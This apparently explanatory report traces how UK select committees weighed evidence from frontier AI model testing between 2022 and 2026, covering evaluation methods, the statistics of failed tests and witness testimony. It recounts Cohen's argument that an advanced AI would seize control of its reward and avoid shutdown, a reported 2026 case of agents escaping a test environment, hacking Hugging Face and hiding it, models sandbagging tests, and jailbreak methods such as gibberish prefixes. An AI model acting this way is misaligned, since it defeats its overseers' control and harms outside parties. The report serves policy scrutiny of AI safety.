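# How UK parliamentary committees have used evidence from frontier AI model testing, 2022 to 2026

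## How select committees take evidence and how AI models are tested

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs, peers or both that takes evidence on a subject and reports to Parliament with recommendations. Since 2022, four select committees in the UK Parliament have examined artificial intelligence (AI). Some of their questions were technical: what frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) can do, how people assess those abilities, and whether a model could help cause a catastrophe.

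The main source of technical answers is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Committee members do not run evaluations themselves, so they hear about them from the companies that build the models, officials, outside researchers, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body. A committee's conclusion that a danger is serious or remote may be based on a test result, an expert's opinion, a reported incident, or only the absence of evidence so far, and readers usually have to check the footnotes to find out which.

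### How a committee takes evidence

Only backbenchers may sit on select committees, so that ministers do not scrutinise themselves, according to *Select committees*, a guide by the Institute for Government, a think tank. Most of the well-known Commons committees each cover one government department, with up to 11 members examining its spending, policies and administration. Lords committees cover subjects instead, and UK Parliament's *Select Committees* notes that peers have more time to spend on them than MPs do. Joint committees have members from both Houses.

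| Committee | Members | What it examines | Its work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (the science committee) | MPs | Government policy on science and technology | Inquiry into the governance of AI, from October 2022 |
| Communications and Digital Committee (the Lords committee) | Peers | The media, digital and creative industries | Inquiry into large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, 2023–24 |
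| Joint Committee on Human Rights (the human rights committee) | MPs and peers | Human rights in the UK, across all departments | Inquiry into human rights and the regulation of AI, 2025–26 |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the business committee) | MPs | The department of the same name | Inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance, from October 2026 |

An inquiry usually begins when a committee publishes its terms of reference and invites written evidence, which anyone may submit. The committee also invites witnesses to give oral evidence and questions them in panels, normally in public. UK Parliament's *Guidance for giving evidence to a House of Commons select committee* describes the last step as a report with recommendations for the government, and adds that committees can depart from this pattern. Some scrutiny takes place without an inquiry. In September 2026,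 the chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the AI minister. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked, among other things, how confident the government was that developers were testing their models properly before release.

Committee staff number every question in a transcript, and in a long inquiry the numbering continues from one hearing to the next. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), from its first session on large language models, covers questions 1 to 11. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had reached question 653 of its own inquiry by the hearing in its *Oral evidence* (2023), eight weeks later. Reports cite an answer by its question number, such as "Q13", and a written submission by a reference code.

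This system lets a reader check the source of a statement. For instance, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states early on that frontier AI is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks. The footnote reads "Q6–7; Q13; Q16; Q23", which refers to witnesses' answers to five questions in oral evidence. Those witnesses may have had test results in mind, but the footnote does not cite any. A reader looking for a test has to check the transcript to see whether a witness named one, then find it separately.

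Select committees have limited power to compel evidence. Each House lets its committees "send for persons, papers and records", but this power does not extend to ministers, MPs or peers, and the Institute for Government reports a general acceptance that committees have no real means of enforcing it against anyone else. Committees seldom issue a formal summons, and rely mostly on goodwill and the embarrassment a witness would face for not appearing. AI adds a further difficulty because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, which the business committee describes as outside the UK's jurisdictional reach.

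Select committees can make recommendations to the government, but they cannot make law or policy. Ministers have undertaken to respond within two months of a report's publication where possible, and the web page for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), dated 14 September 2026, includes the deadline. Replies often come late. The government may accept a recommendation in full or in part, or reject it, and a committee that is dissatisfied with the reply can publish it with comments or take more evidence. Commons committees cease to exist when Parliament is dissolved before a general election, as it was before the July 2024 election, and their successors decide whether to continue unfinished work.

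### What Parliament counts as evidence

At Westminster, "evidence" is a procedural term for anything a person or organisation formally submits or says to a committee and the committee accepts, whether that is a peer-reviewed experiment or a paragraph of opinion. Parliamentary privilege prevents this evidence from being used in court.

The most useful study of how committees handle evidence is *Good Evidence* (2023), by the political scientist Marc Geddes. It draws on a thematic analysis of 50 interviews, 26 with MPs and 24 with officials, gathered during his year-long fellowship with the Commons Environmental Audit Committee in 2021–22. Staff read the written evidence and condense it into briefings, while MPs told Geddes that they skim it or "cherry pick". Staff judge a submission first by who sent it, then by why the sender might have written, and then by how it might be received politically.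 They follow up key references, but Geddes found less interest in method. Members give most of their attention to oral evidence, and staff usually give it precedence when drafting the report, partly because it provides quotable lines. In Geddes's earlier count of oral witnesses, 8 per cent were academics, 17 per cent came from the private sector, and 45 per cent were ministers, civil servants or representatives of other public bodies.

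Only 26 of the 95 MPs whom Geddes invited agreed to be interviewed, and Geddes suspects that they take committee work more seriously than the rest. The interviews also predate the AI inquiries. Still, the habits they record matter for AI testing, where two results with the same headline can rest on very different amounts of work. A committee that judges evidence by the sender's reputation will tend to treat the two alike. A caveat in a submission's appendix will reach most members only if an official puts it in the briefing or a witness says it aloud.

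A more common complaint about select committees is that their members grandstand. In *UK parliamentary select committees crowdsourcing for evidence-based policy or grandstanding?*, the LSE GV314 Group (2020) surveyed 919 people who had given written or oral evidence. It found some grandstanding, but apparently not enough to undermine the committees' evidence-gathering. Together, the two studies suggest that members are mostly sincere and short of time, and that committees are weakest at checking methods.

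### What an evaluation measures

On 8 November 2023, Matt Clifford, who had been the Prime Minister's representative for the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, told the science committee that safety was about two things. The first was what powerful systems can do and who has access to those capabilities, and the second was how closely the systems' actions match what their users intend. Evaluations divide along roughly these lines.

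In a capability test, testers give the model a task and record whether it succeeds. The task might be to find a flaw in software or correct a mistake in a laboratory procedure. Testers often use tasks graded from easy to very hard so that they can track progress from one model to the next. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament, reported one such result, AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

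Tests of behaviour look at what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it stays within the rules of a task when breaking them would be quicker, or whether it reports its own mistakes. These tests matter more for agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, than for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. In practice, the line between testing behaviour and testing capability can blur, because a test can reveal how a model behaves whatever it was designed to measure. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), recounts that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI agents undergoing an internal evaluation escaped the test environment, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and took steps to hide what they had done.

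In safeguard tests, testers largely assume that a model has a dangerous capability and measure how hard it is for users to access. Most commercial models refuse certain requests, and many have filters that screen inputs and outputs. Testers try to get past these defences as a determined user would, by rephrasing a request, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces or wrapping it in a story, and see how long the defences last. A model can therefore look dangerous on a capability test and fairly safe on a safeguard test, and both results can be right. The safeguard result offers little reassurance if the model is open-weight, because anyone can download its trained parameters and remove the refusals, and the developer cannot recall it.

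### Who runs the tests

Developers do most of the testing, and much of what the public knows about it comes from their system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and safeguards. Clifford told MPs that OpenAI finished building GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, largely in-house with a few outside contractors. He thought this was responsible but saw two weaknesses in relying on such testing. He said private companies do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them adequately. He also said OpenAI could spend six months on testing because it had no serious rival at the time, and that once it had rivals, it would lose business for every month it spent testing.

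Outside evaluators, including companies and non-profits, fill part of the gap. Several work in Britain. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) names Apollo Research and Faculty AI among the firms that have grown up around AISI. Outside evaluators can test a released model much as any customer can, but they need the developer's permission, known as pre-deployment access, to test one before release. Those that depend on this permission have a reason not to annoy the developer.

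AISI also needs permission, although it is part of the state. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who was among the first witnesses to the Lords inquiry that September. The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. According to Rough, its primary role is to test new models for potentially harmful capabilities before and after release. It has also built Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, which several other countries' institutes now use.

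AISI has never had a legal right to see a model. Its early access rested on a voluntary agreement announced at the summit, under which nine developers said they would work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. MPs were soon asking how well the companies were keeping this commitment. When a company did cooperate, the terms could be generous. Clifford described "logging-free access", which meant that the developer would not use the testers' inputs in any future version of the model. This protection is useful when the inputs might reveal how a government thinks about biological weapons.

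Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models. According to Rough, the government had introduced no such legislation by October 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access resumed after 17 days. No British law prevented this request from interrupting the institute's central task. The business committee, which wants Parliament to put access on a statutory footing, noted in its November report that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

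### Why effort matters

An evaluation measures a model together with everything the testers did to get a good performance out of it. The testers choose the wording of the instructions, whether the model can search the web or run code, how long it can work, how many attempts it gets and whether to give it extra training on the subject first. Specialists call this work elicitation. Because of it, a team that asks a model once in plain English and a team that spends a month building tools for the same model may honestly report opposite results.

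Clifford told the science committee that, at a minimum, governments should have access to a model in whatever form the public will get it. If the company will offer only a chatbot, testers can use the chatbot. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on material they choose, testers must fine-tune it too. If the company plans to release the whole model openly, testers need the whole model. Clifford thought many of the companies would say this standard did not go far enough. The hardest part was that testers must anticipate what a bad actor would try, and a bad actor may have more time than they do.

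### What a failed test can tell a legislator

Suppose a tester asks a model to do something dangerous, such as breaking into a replica of a company's network, and the model fails in all ten independent runs. A witness might naturally tell a committee that the model cannot do the task.

A model that fails a task in all ten test runs may still be able to do it. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. A model that succeeds one time in twenty will fail all ten runs about 60 per cent of the time, so ten failures are very weak evidence against that success rate. Even a model that succeeds one time in five has about an 11 per cent chance of failing all ten.

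When all ten attempts fail, statisticians usually calculate how high the true success rate, *p*, could be before the chance of that result fell below 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)^10 equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent, which is the 95 per cent upper bound. Ten failures in ten attempts are therefore still compatible with a true success rate of one in four.

More runs lower the bound, but slowly. When every run fails, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so it is about 3 per cent after 100 runs and takes about 300 to fall below 1 per cent. Whether 3 per cent is low enough depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for the person trying. It may be if a failure sets off an alarm. It isn't if they can easily keep trying unnoticed, because 100 attempts with a 3 per cent chance each give about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

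Failed runs, however many, cannot fully rule out success. The 3 per cent bound applies only to one task, set in one way, with one set of tools and one time limit. If a badly written instruction caused all 100 attempts to fail, the tester has learned more about the instruction than about the model. A different network, better tools or further fine-tuning would each require a new test, and the earlier bound could not be used to predict the result. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and perform below its ability.

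One clean success is more informative than a failure because it proves that the model can do the task under the test conditions. However, an undefended replica network is easier to attack than a real one.

A committee member who hears that testing found no sign of an ability can ask how many runs there were, what help the model had, and who chose the tasks. Witnesses do not always give these details. In the November 2023 hearing, Clifford said it was an open question whether the models could carry out a large cyber-attack or help to plan a biological one from end to end. Clifford then gave the government's view that "today the risk, from today's models, is relatively low", but did not mention a task or a number of runs.

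## The Commons science committee's first hearings and interim report, October 2022 to August 2023

The Commons science committee opened its inquiry into the governance of AI on 20 October 2022. On the inquiry's web page, UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the committee raised concerns about ordinary uses of AI, including biased algorithms, a lack of transparency and unexplained decisions. It said it would examine the government's plans, which were due in a white paper. It did not mention catastrophic risk or the testing of frontier models. Written evidence was due by 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

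Before the committee's first hearing, on 25 January 2023, its chair, Greg Clark, asked the new chatbot ChatGPT for three questions that a select committee might ask about regulating AI. Within two seconds it produced three very similar to the committee's own. The clerks thought it had probably drawn on the inquiry's terms of reference, although ChatGPT could not then search the web and was trained mostly on text written before 2022.

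The committee took its main oral evidence on extreme risk in January and February, before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Its hearings then moved on to medicine, education, the creative industries and policing. The government published the white paper on 29 March. At the end of May, AI researchers and company heads signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and a week later the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety. In its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2023), the committee wrote that the pace of change had surprised even well-informed observers.

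### What the Oxford researchers argued

The first witnesses were Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher there. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, Osborne answered a question about bias by saying that an AI system works towards the goal people state, which may differ from the one they have in mind. His example was a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a piece of steak for pulling a child out of the Seine. The dog then rescued another child every other day or so, until an investigation found that it was pushing the children in.

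Cohen applied this to superhuman AI, meaning AI that does pretty much any task better than people do. Developers train AI for long-term tasks much as people train animals, by giving or withholding a reward. A dog that finds the treat cupboard no longer needs to obey, and a bear would probably just take the treats from its trainer. Cohen argued that a system much cleverer than its makers would be like the bear, because it would get more reward by seizing control of the reward than by doing as it was told. He said it would then put as much energy as it could into keeping that control, leaving none for humans, and "could kill everyone".

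Cohen thought the danger came from agents that plan far ahead using a learned model of the world. In his view, a system that only makes predictions, or only imitates a person, would have no such reason to take over. He wanted regulators to restrict the design of the planning agents' algorithms and leave other AI alone.

Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative member, asked why people could not just switch an AI off. Cohen replied that a clever enough system would not cause alarm until people could no longer switch it off, and might first copy itself to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic and asked whether repeated trials could at least show that an AI was doing what its users wanted, even if nobody could see how it worked. Cohen said that for a truly catastrophic failure, "running it through a bunch of tests is not going to help much".

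This was the morning's most important answer for evaluations. If Cohen is right, a dangerous system and a safe one would both behave well in a test, so a good result would not show that a system was safe. His claim would also be hard to disprove. A test could have supported it, though, by catching a weaker system tampering with its own reward or gaming its goal. Researchers had already published many cases of game-playing programs scoring points in ways their designers never intended, but Cohen did not mention them.

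Another Conservative, Aaron Bell, compared the worry to the old fear that the particle accelerator at CERN might end the universe. Cohen answered that academics had dropped the CERN fear after examining it closely, but that this worry held up better the more they examined it. Osborne also found the bleak scenario realistic, because AI could threaten people as people had threatened the dodo. Neither would commit to a date for superhuman AI. Cohen saw a small chance that it would arrive within five years and some chance that it would take another 60.

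Osborne's more immediate worry was an arms race. He told MPs that Google had publicly said it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted when releasing AI tools, because of competition from OpenAI. Computer Weekly led its report on the session with his warning about an arms race.

Neither witness offered a test result. Their case for extreme risk was theoretical, supported by analogies and the opinions of other academics. The only trial of a real model that either described was Osborne's report that ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with a pair of scissors and a sticking plaster. He gave this as an example of how limited the models of the day were, and did not say how the question was worded or how many times it was tried.

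### The witnesses who were less worried

On 22 February the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee heard from Google, Microsoft and BT. Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK said he was "not worried about the future" and described AI as a co-pilot for people. Metcalfe, who had been sceptical in January, now pressed the companies on whether an AI might decide that humans were the obstacle and remove them. Katherine Fletcher, also a Conservative, then asked about Cohen's long-term planning algorithms, and what would happen if someone told one to cure climate change and it decided to get rid of all the cows.

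Milward replied that he did not know what a long-term planning algorithm was, and that Microsoft was not developing one. Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation team, said that humans set an AI's objective, choose its data and monitor it, so she did not share the concern that it could get out of control. Adrian Joseph, BT's chief data and AI officer, trusted in keeping a human in the loop and using other models to check the results.

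None of this really answered Cohen. He started from the fact that humans set the objective, and argued that a capable enough system will pursue it in ways they did not want and cannot stop. The companies could fairly have said that nothing they were building came close to such a system, and Milward more or less did. But that was a claim about their current products, and they gave no test evidence for it.

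The Google and Microsoft witnesses described how their companies tested products. Gennai's team tried to break each Google product by attacking it on each of the company's ethical principles. Google also published "model cards", which she likened to the nutrition label on a cereal packet. Microsoft tested first with its own engineers and staff volunteers, then with members of the public from a waiting list. Milward defended releasing products early, arguing that a product developed in secret would go wrong. He said Microsoft had learned a great deal from a journalist's recent conversation with the chatbot in its Bing search engine, which had gone in a worrying direction. When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked whether the advance testers were a diverse group, he did not know.

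The three companies gave no failure rate for any model, and no committee member asked for one. The committee therefore learned that models had been tested, and roughly how, but did not learn the results.

Two senior academics gave evidence next. Dame Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton was mostly concerned that Britain would fall behind without its own large language model, and told the committee, "Now is not the time to stop." Sir Nigel Shadbolt of Oxford was encouraged that the companies were alert to the issues.

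### The twelve challenges

The committee published its interim report on 31 August 2023, having received more than 100 written submissions and heard 24 witnesses. ChatGPT wrote the first paragraph, as the committee reveals in the second. The main chapter sets out twelve challenges that any system of AI governance must meet:

- bias
- privacy
- misrepresentation, such as faked recordings
- access to data
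- access to computing power
- the "black box"
- open-source code
- copyright
- liability for harm
- employment
- international coordination
- the "existential" challenge.

The committee first gave its own view of what AI is. It wrote that people should not see AI as magic, or as something that creates "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent ...". This conclusion rested on academics' views about the limits of early 2023 models and on newspaper stories about chatbots that invented articles, spread misinformation or leaked data. It was a fair description of most products then on sale. But Cohen had been talking about later systems, and three years later MPs would be reading about agents that broke out of a test environment on their own initiative.

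### The black box challenge

The inquiry had covered the black box challenge from the start. The committee said that some models "cannot explain why they produce a particular result", which makes it hard to meet transparency requirements.

The sources on explainability were all opinions. Osborne asked how far an AI should be able to explain itself. Burges Salmon, a law firm, wrote that the better a model performs, the less explainable it is likely to be. Joseph called the human brain "the ultimate black box". But the head of the drug discovery firm Exscientia said his company's tools were not black boxes, because scientists could trace a prediction back to the data behind it. Shadbolt thought it "a counsel of despair" to accept that future models would be inscrutable, and wanted society to demand better.

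A group of researchers and doctors in Birmingham made the submission most relevant to testing. They pointed out that other parts of medicine are also fairly opaque, and argued that explanations should not be compulsory for a treatment proved safe and effective. On this view, a good enough test can replace an explanation, but Cohen had told the same committee that this was not true for the gravest risks. The committee included the Birmingham argument in its report but left out Cohen's exchange with Metcalfe, so readers would not know that witnesses disagreed on whether testing could solve the problem.

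The interim report also left out the best example about testing that the committee had heard. In January 2023 Manish Patel, who runs a medical AI firm called Jiva.ai, described an algorithm that seemed excellent at finding breast cancer in scans. When its developers looked into how it worked, they found it was reading a corner of the image where the diagnosis was already printed.

### The existential challenge

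The existential challenge is the last of the twelve. The committee wrote cautiously that "some people think that AI is a major threat to human life" and that, if that is possible, governance needs to protect national security. National security measures might stop a hostile state or a terrorist from using AI to make a weapon, but it is less clear what they would do about a system that escapes its makers' control, which was Cohen's fear.

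The section opens with forecasts from two men who were by then working for the government. Ian Hogarth, chair of its new AI taskforce, had written in the *Financial Times* that "God-like AI" might make the human race obsolete or destroy it. Matt Clifford had said in an interview reported by *The Times* that the models expected in two years could be dangerous enough to kill many humans, though not all. The committee cited no measurements to support either forecast.

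Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge researcher, made a written submission on how AI could threaten security, including through new biological or chemical weapons, accidental escalation and the weakening of nuclear deterrence. According to CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, they also argued that extreme risks might need regulation that cuts across sectors and acts in advance.

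The committee used Osborne and Cohen's evidence mainly for its ideas about diplomacy. Osborne had suggested that the rules on nuclear weapons might serve as a model. Cohen had imagined a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would kill everyone if pressed, and said nobody would race to reach it once everyone understood this. The interim report leaves out his argument about rewards, the dog and the bear, which was his reason for thinking the danger existed.

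The committee drew on journalism for the sceptics' views. Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, had complained that talk of human-level AI "takes the oxygen out of the room" for other discussions. An editor at *MIT Technology Review* had suggested that if something sounds like bad science fiction, maybe it is. The committee also cited the government's white paper, which called existential risks "high impact but low probability". The committee did not ask how the government had estimated the probability, a question the Lords committee took up in 2024.

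The committee offered no estimate of its own and did not say which side it believed. It rejected a pause in AI development because it thought nobody could enforce one. It wrote that calls for regulation from AI's leaders "cannot responsibly be ignored", but that established companies sometimes favour regulation because it keeps out competitors.

### No developer's test results

The committee used no developer's test results in its interim report. One of the report's 202 footnotes, in the section on open-source code, cites OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report of March 2023, but only to show how much OpenAI withheld about the model's size, data and training.

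OpenAI had published a system card alongside GPT-4, with test evidence on the questions MPs had been discussing. More than 50 outside experts had probed the model. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had run early tests of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective at doing so. This evidence was limited because the testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version, but the committee could still have compared it with Cohen's theory and the companies' assurances.

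The committee could use test evidence when it was available, as it was for police facial recognition. It cited a study by the National Physical Laboratory. Tony Mansfield, a scientist there, told MPs that the software became biased against black people when operators set the threshold for a match too low, but he believed that the Metropolitan Police used safer settings. The campaign group Big Brother Watch put the threshold for this risk at 0.6 and said that the force had gone as low as 0.55 in 2017 and 2018. The committee printed both accounts, so readers could see what the test had measured and whether its conditions matched real use. The report's section on existential risk contains no evidence that readers could check in this way.

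### The summit and the government's reply

Before the summit, the committee asked for the twelve challenges to form the basis of the discussions and for as many countries as possible to be invited. It also wanted a separate forum for like-minded democracies to protect each other against hostile uses of AI. It asked the government to publish the taskforce's membership and terms of reference, and urged it to introduce a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the session starting that November.

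The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee noted Rishi Sunak's announcement that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give early or priority access to their models for safety research. It also quoted his remark to another committee that much could be done without legislation, by getting access to the models and evaluating them. But it did not ask for anything on testing, and it did not ask which models the companies would hand over, when they would do so, or whether Parliament would see the results. It raised the question of access only after the AI Safety Summit.

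As the summit closed, Clark reminded the government that existential risk was "just one of the 12 governance challenges". In the same comment, published by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, he said that many of the present-day problems needed an urgent response.

The government replied on 16 November 2023. According to Wiggin's *Governance of AI Report*, a law firm's summary, ministers agreed with all twelve challenges and listed what they had already done about them, including the summit and its declaration, the taskforce and the new AI Safety Institute. They declined to bring in a bill because they did not want to rush to legislate, and would first learn about AI's capabilities and risks from this work and from their dealings with the leading companies. Bristows, another law firm, adds in its *AI Governance Update* that the government was setting up a central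 team to monitor AI risks and had confirmed the taskforce's members and terms of reference. Bristows thought much of the reply repeated earlier announcements. Neither firm mentions any test results in the reply, or a separate answer on the black box or existential challenge.

Ministers had now put off legislation until there was evidence about what the models could do, and much of that evidence would have to come from tests that the companies were free to refuse.

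## What the Lords committee heard about testing, July 2023 to January 2024

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened its inquiry into large language models on 7 July 2023, eight weeks before MPs on the science committee published their interim report. According to the inquiry's web page, *Large language models*, the aim was to examine what needed to happen over the next one to three years. Written evidence was due by 5 September, and hearings ran from 12 September to 28 November.

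The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence, according to the inquiry's final report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, was the committee's specialist adviser. Few of the witnesses who discussed testing gave a result, and most described how people test models or predicted what later models would do.

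### The taskforce and its chair

Ian Hogarth had chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce for 11 weeks when he appeared at the Communications and Digital Committee's first hearing, on 12 September. He said that when he arrived, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one machine learning researcher, who had dropped out of a PhD to advise the Secretary of State. He now had ten people with experience of frontier AI. Hiring more was difficult because companies would pay candidates ten times as much.

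Hogarth did not want the government to rely on companies "marking their own homework". He cited the GPT-4 system card, which he called a "really earnest effort" by OpenAI to assess its model. But he objected to a private company judging the safety of its own product, and he thought this could not continue as the technology became more powerful.

Hogarth said the taskforce could "start to" evaluate models itself, for instance by testing whether a model would help someone carry out a cyber-attack. That would require people who could fine-tune a model and extend its abilities in one area, working with officials who understood the threat. The head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had joined his advisory board for this reason. Hogarth was describing a plan and did not report a completed evaluation, and no committee member asked for one.

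He said the computing power available to a single model had grown 100 million times in a decade, and forecast that it might grow up to another million times in the next. He concluded that people were underrating AI, though neither figure measured what a model could do.

Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that releases its models openly, told peers that methods for measuring reliability were "very underdeveloped". He said some evaluation consisted of specialists "just playing around" with a model. The month before, at an event in Las Vegas, researchers had sent hundreds of thousands of messages to language models, including one of Stability's, to provoke unsafe behaviour. Brooks did not say how often they succeeded. He wanted more public money for research and for open models, which would have helped his company.

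Hogarth also had a conflict of interest, because he had invested in some of the AI companies whose models his taskforce might test. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked how he was dealing with this. He said he had gone through every investment with Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, and had agreed to sell some of them, even though his job was unpaid.

Stowell welcomed this but wanted the arrangements made public. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's dated list of the inquiry's papers, *Large language models* (2023), includes two letters from her to Munby that autumn and one reply. At the final hearing, in November, Stowell said she and Munby were still discussing the matter.

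### Limited or existential risk

On 19 September Stowell asked a panel whether large language models posed a limited risk or an existential one. Phil Blunsom, a professor at Oxford, was then chief scientist at Cohere, which he described to the Communications and Digital Committee as a company that builds and sells language models. He put language models in the limited category, taking existential risk to mean human extinction and limited risk to mean anything less, which could still be serious. He did not think they called for a national response on the scale of those to nuclear proliferation or climate change.

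Blunsom cited no test, and his employer had an obvious interest in his answer. But Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had often warned about superhuman AI, said he "would not completely disagree" about the models that existed then. Blunsom's view deserves more weight because someone known for such warnings shared much of it.

The witnesses differed more about what might come next. Russell called language models one piece of a puzzle, and thought the biggest missing piece was long-term planning in the real world. The Go-playing program AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead. If a robot that sends its motors a command every millisecond looked the same number of steps ahead, it would be planning for less than a tenth of a second. People avoid this problem by planning at several levels, so they can decide to attend a hearing at the House of Lords without first working out each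 movement needed to get there.

Some of Russell's colleagues thought humanity might have only five years to prepare for systems that could plan in this way. He was more conservative, but could not say with certainty that such systems were more than 20 years away. No test of a 2023 model could confirm these forecasts. But Russell, like Michael Cohen in his evidence to MPs in January, identified an ability that testers could look for.

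Chris Anley, chief scientist at the cybersecurity company NCC Group, told the committee that the company's investigations of attacks on its clients had found "little to no direct evidence" of attackers using AI. Its wider research had turned up anecdotes about fake emails, fake websites and cloned voices. NCC had also studied how attackers might use language models, and found that the models made them slightly more efficient and capable. Anley called the overall increase in risk "small to moderate".

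Anley did not name the models or quantify the gain. Incident records can also miss the use of chatbots, since an investigator may be unable to tell whether one helped to write a malicious program. But his modest estimate is more believable because a company that sells protection against cyber-attacks has little reason to play down the threat.

### Getting past the safeguards

Lyric Jain, the head of Logically, a company that detects disinformation for governments and social media platforms, gave the committee its clearest measured result. Logically had taken a random sample of disinformation and used it to prompt models that were supposed to have safeguards. Jain said 85 per cent of the prompts got past the safeguards.

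He did not tell the hearing how many prompts the company had tried, which models it had used or how it had defined success. The number of prompts greatly affects how precise the figure is. If 17 of 20 prompts got through, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 97 per cent. With 1,000 prompts and the same success rate, the range would narrow to about 83 to 87 per cent. Even at 62 per cent, the safeguards would have failed more often than they worked. The test did not show whether anyone would believe the disinformation. A high figure was also good for Logically's business.

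Russell also reported, without giving a success rate, that several research groups, including his own, had found strings of gibberish that, when placed before a question, made a model ignore its safety training. A picture of the Eiffel Tower, altered in a way that people could not see, had the same effect. Developers had trained models to refuse questions about biological weapons, among other things. Russell's evidence showed that users could get round such refusals, but not that the answers would be useful to a terrorist.

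When Baroness Healy asked Jain for early warning indicators of major risks, he predicted how people would spread disinformation in the coming elections. He expected, for example, false claims that polling stations had moved and, later, that the vote had been stolen. He based this on earlier campaigns rather than on a test of a model.

### What a safety engineer would accept as proof

Russell thought developers should have to prove their systems safe, as the builders of nuclear power stations do. In his example, a regulator asks for a design that will fail no more than once in 10 million years. Tests alone could not establish this, because even 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million years of running without a failure. Engineers in such industries therefore rely on arguments about the design, and use tests as one part of the evidence.

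John McDermid, a professor at the University of York, gave evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee on 8 November, the same day Matt Clifford gave evidence to MPs. McDermid works on safety-critical systems, whose failure could injure or kill people. He said that testing before release was "necessary but far from sufficient", because language models can behave in too many ways for anyone to gain confidence from tests alone. He was also chairman of Rapita Systems, which sells tools for checking safety-critical software, so he had some commercial interest in strict standards.

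Many of these industries require a safety case, which McDermid defined as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a given context. He traced the idea to serious accidents such as the 1988 explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform.

The words "in a given context" are a problem for a general-purpose model. McDermid gave the example of a model that recommends sepsis treatments for adults and might give the wrong advice for children. A hospital could write a safety case for using the model on one ward, but the model's developer cannot write one for every use its customers find, and may not know what those uses are.

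Engineers must also decide what performance they need before they can test for it. Developers usually train a model to do well on average, but McDermid said an average was not very interesting to someone designing a driverless car. Two cars could each miss 1 per cent of obstacles, but one that missed only distant objects would be much safer than one that missed only objects just in front of it.

Safety engineers then design the system so that no single fault can make it dangerous. They may have several components do the same job in different ways and compare the answers. If two components each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both will fail once in a million uses. McDermid believed AI developers could use this approach but said it was "a very ill-explored area".

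Independence would be hard to establish, because two language models that have learned from much the same text may make the same mistake. Russell had explained in September that deliberate attacks make this worse, because people copy a successful attack on software. He contrasted this with seagulls bringing down an aircraft by flying into its engine, which other seagulls do not start copying.

Finally, engineers need to find out why a system failed. McDermid was asked to look into the 2014 shutdown of Britain's air traffic control system. Its designers had found the bug within 45 minutes because they had built the system to be analysed. If they had just switched it back on, he said, it would have failed again in exactly the same way. He did not know how to diagnose a language model in this way, and added, "I do not think anybody does".

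McDermid's example suggests that people who cannot explain a failure may be unable to prevent the next one. This is a partial answer to the Birmingham researchers and doctors who had told MPs that a proven treatment needs no explanation.

McDermid based his judgement on long experience of other industries, not on measurements of how any language model performed. He hoped those industries' methods would work for AI. He also wanted independent testers to publish scores that people could understand, as they do for car safety, so that companies would compete to do well.

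### What an auditor could check

Adriano Koshiyama ran Holistic AI, which audits AI systems for businesses, and called himself "a big believer in auditing". He told the same hearing that testers could already check whether a model used foul language, leaked personal data or followed malicious instructions hidden in its input. They could also test for some invented facts, for instance by comparing a model's summary of a document with the original.

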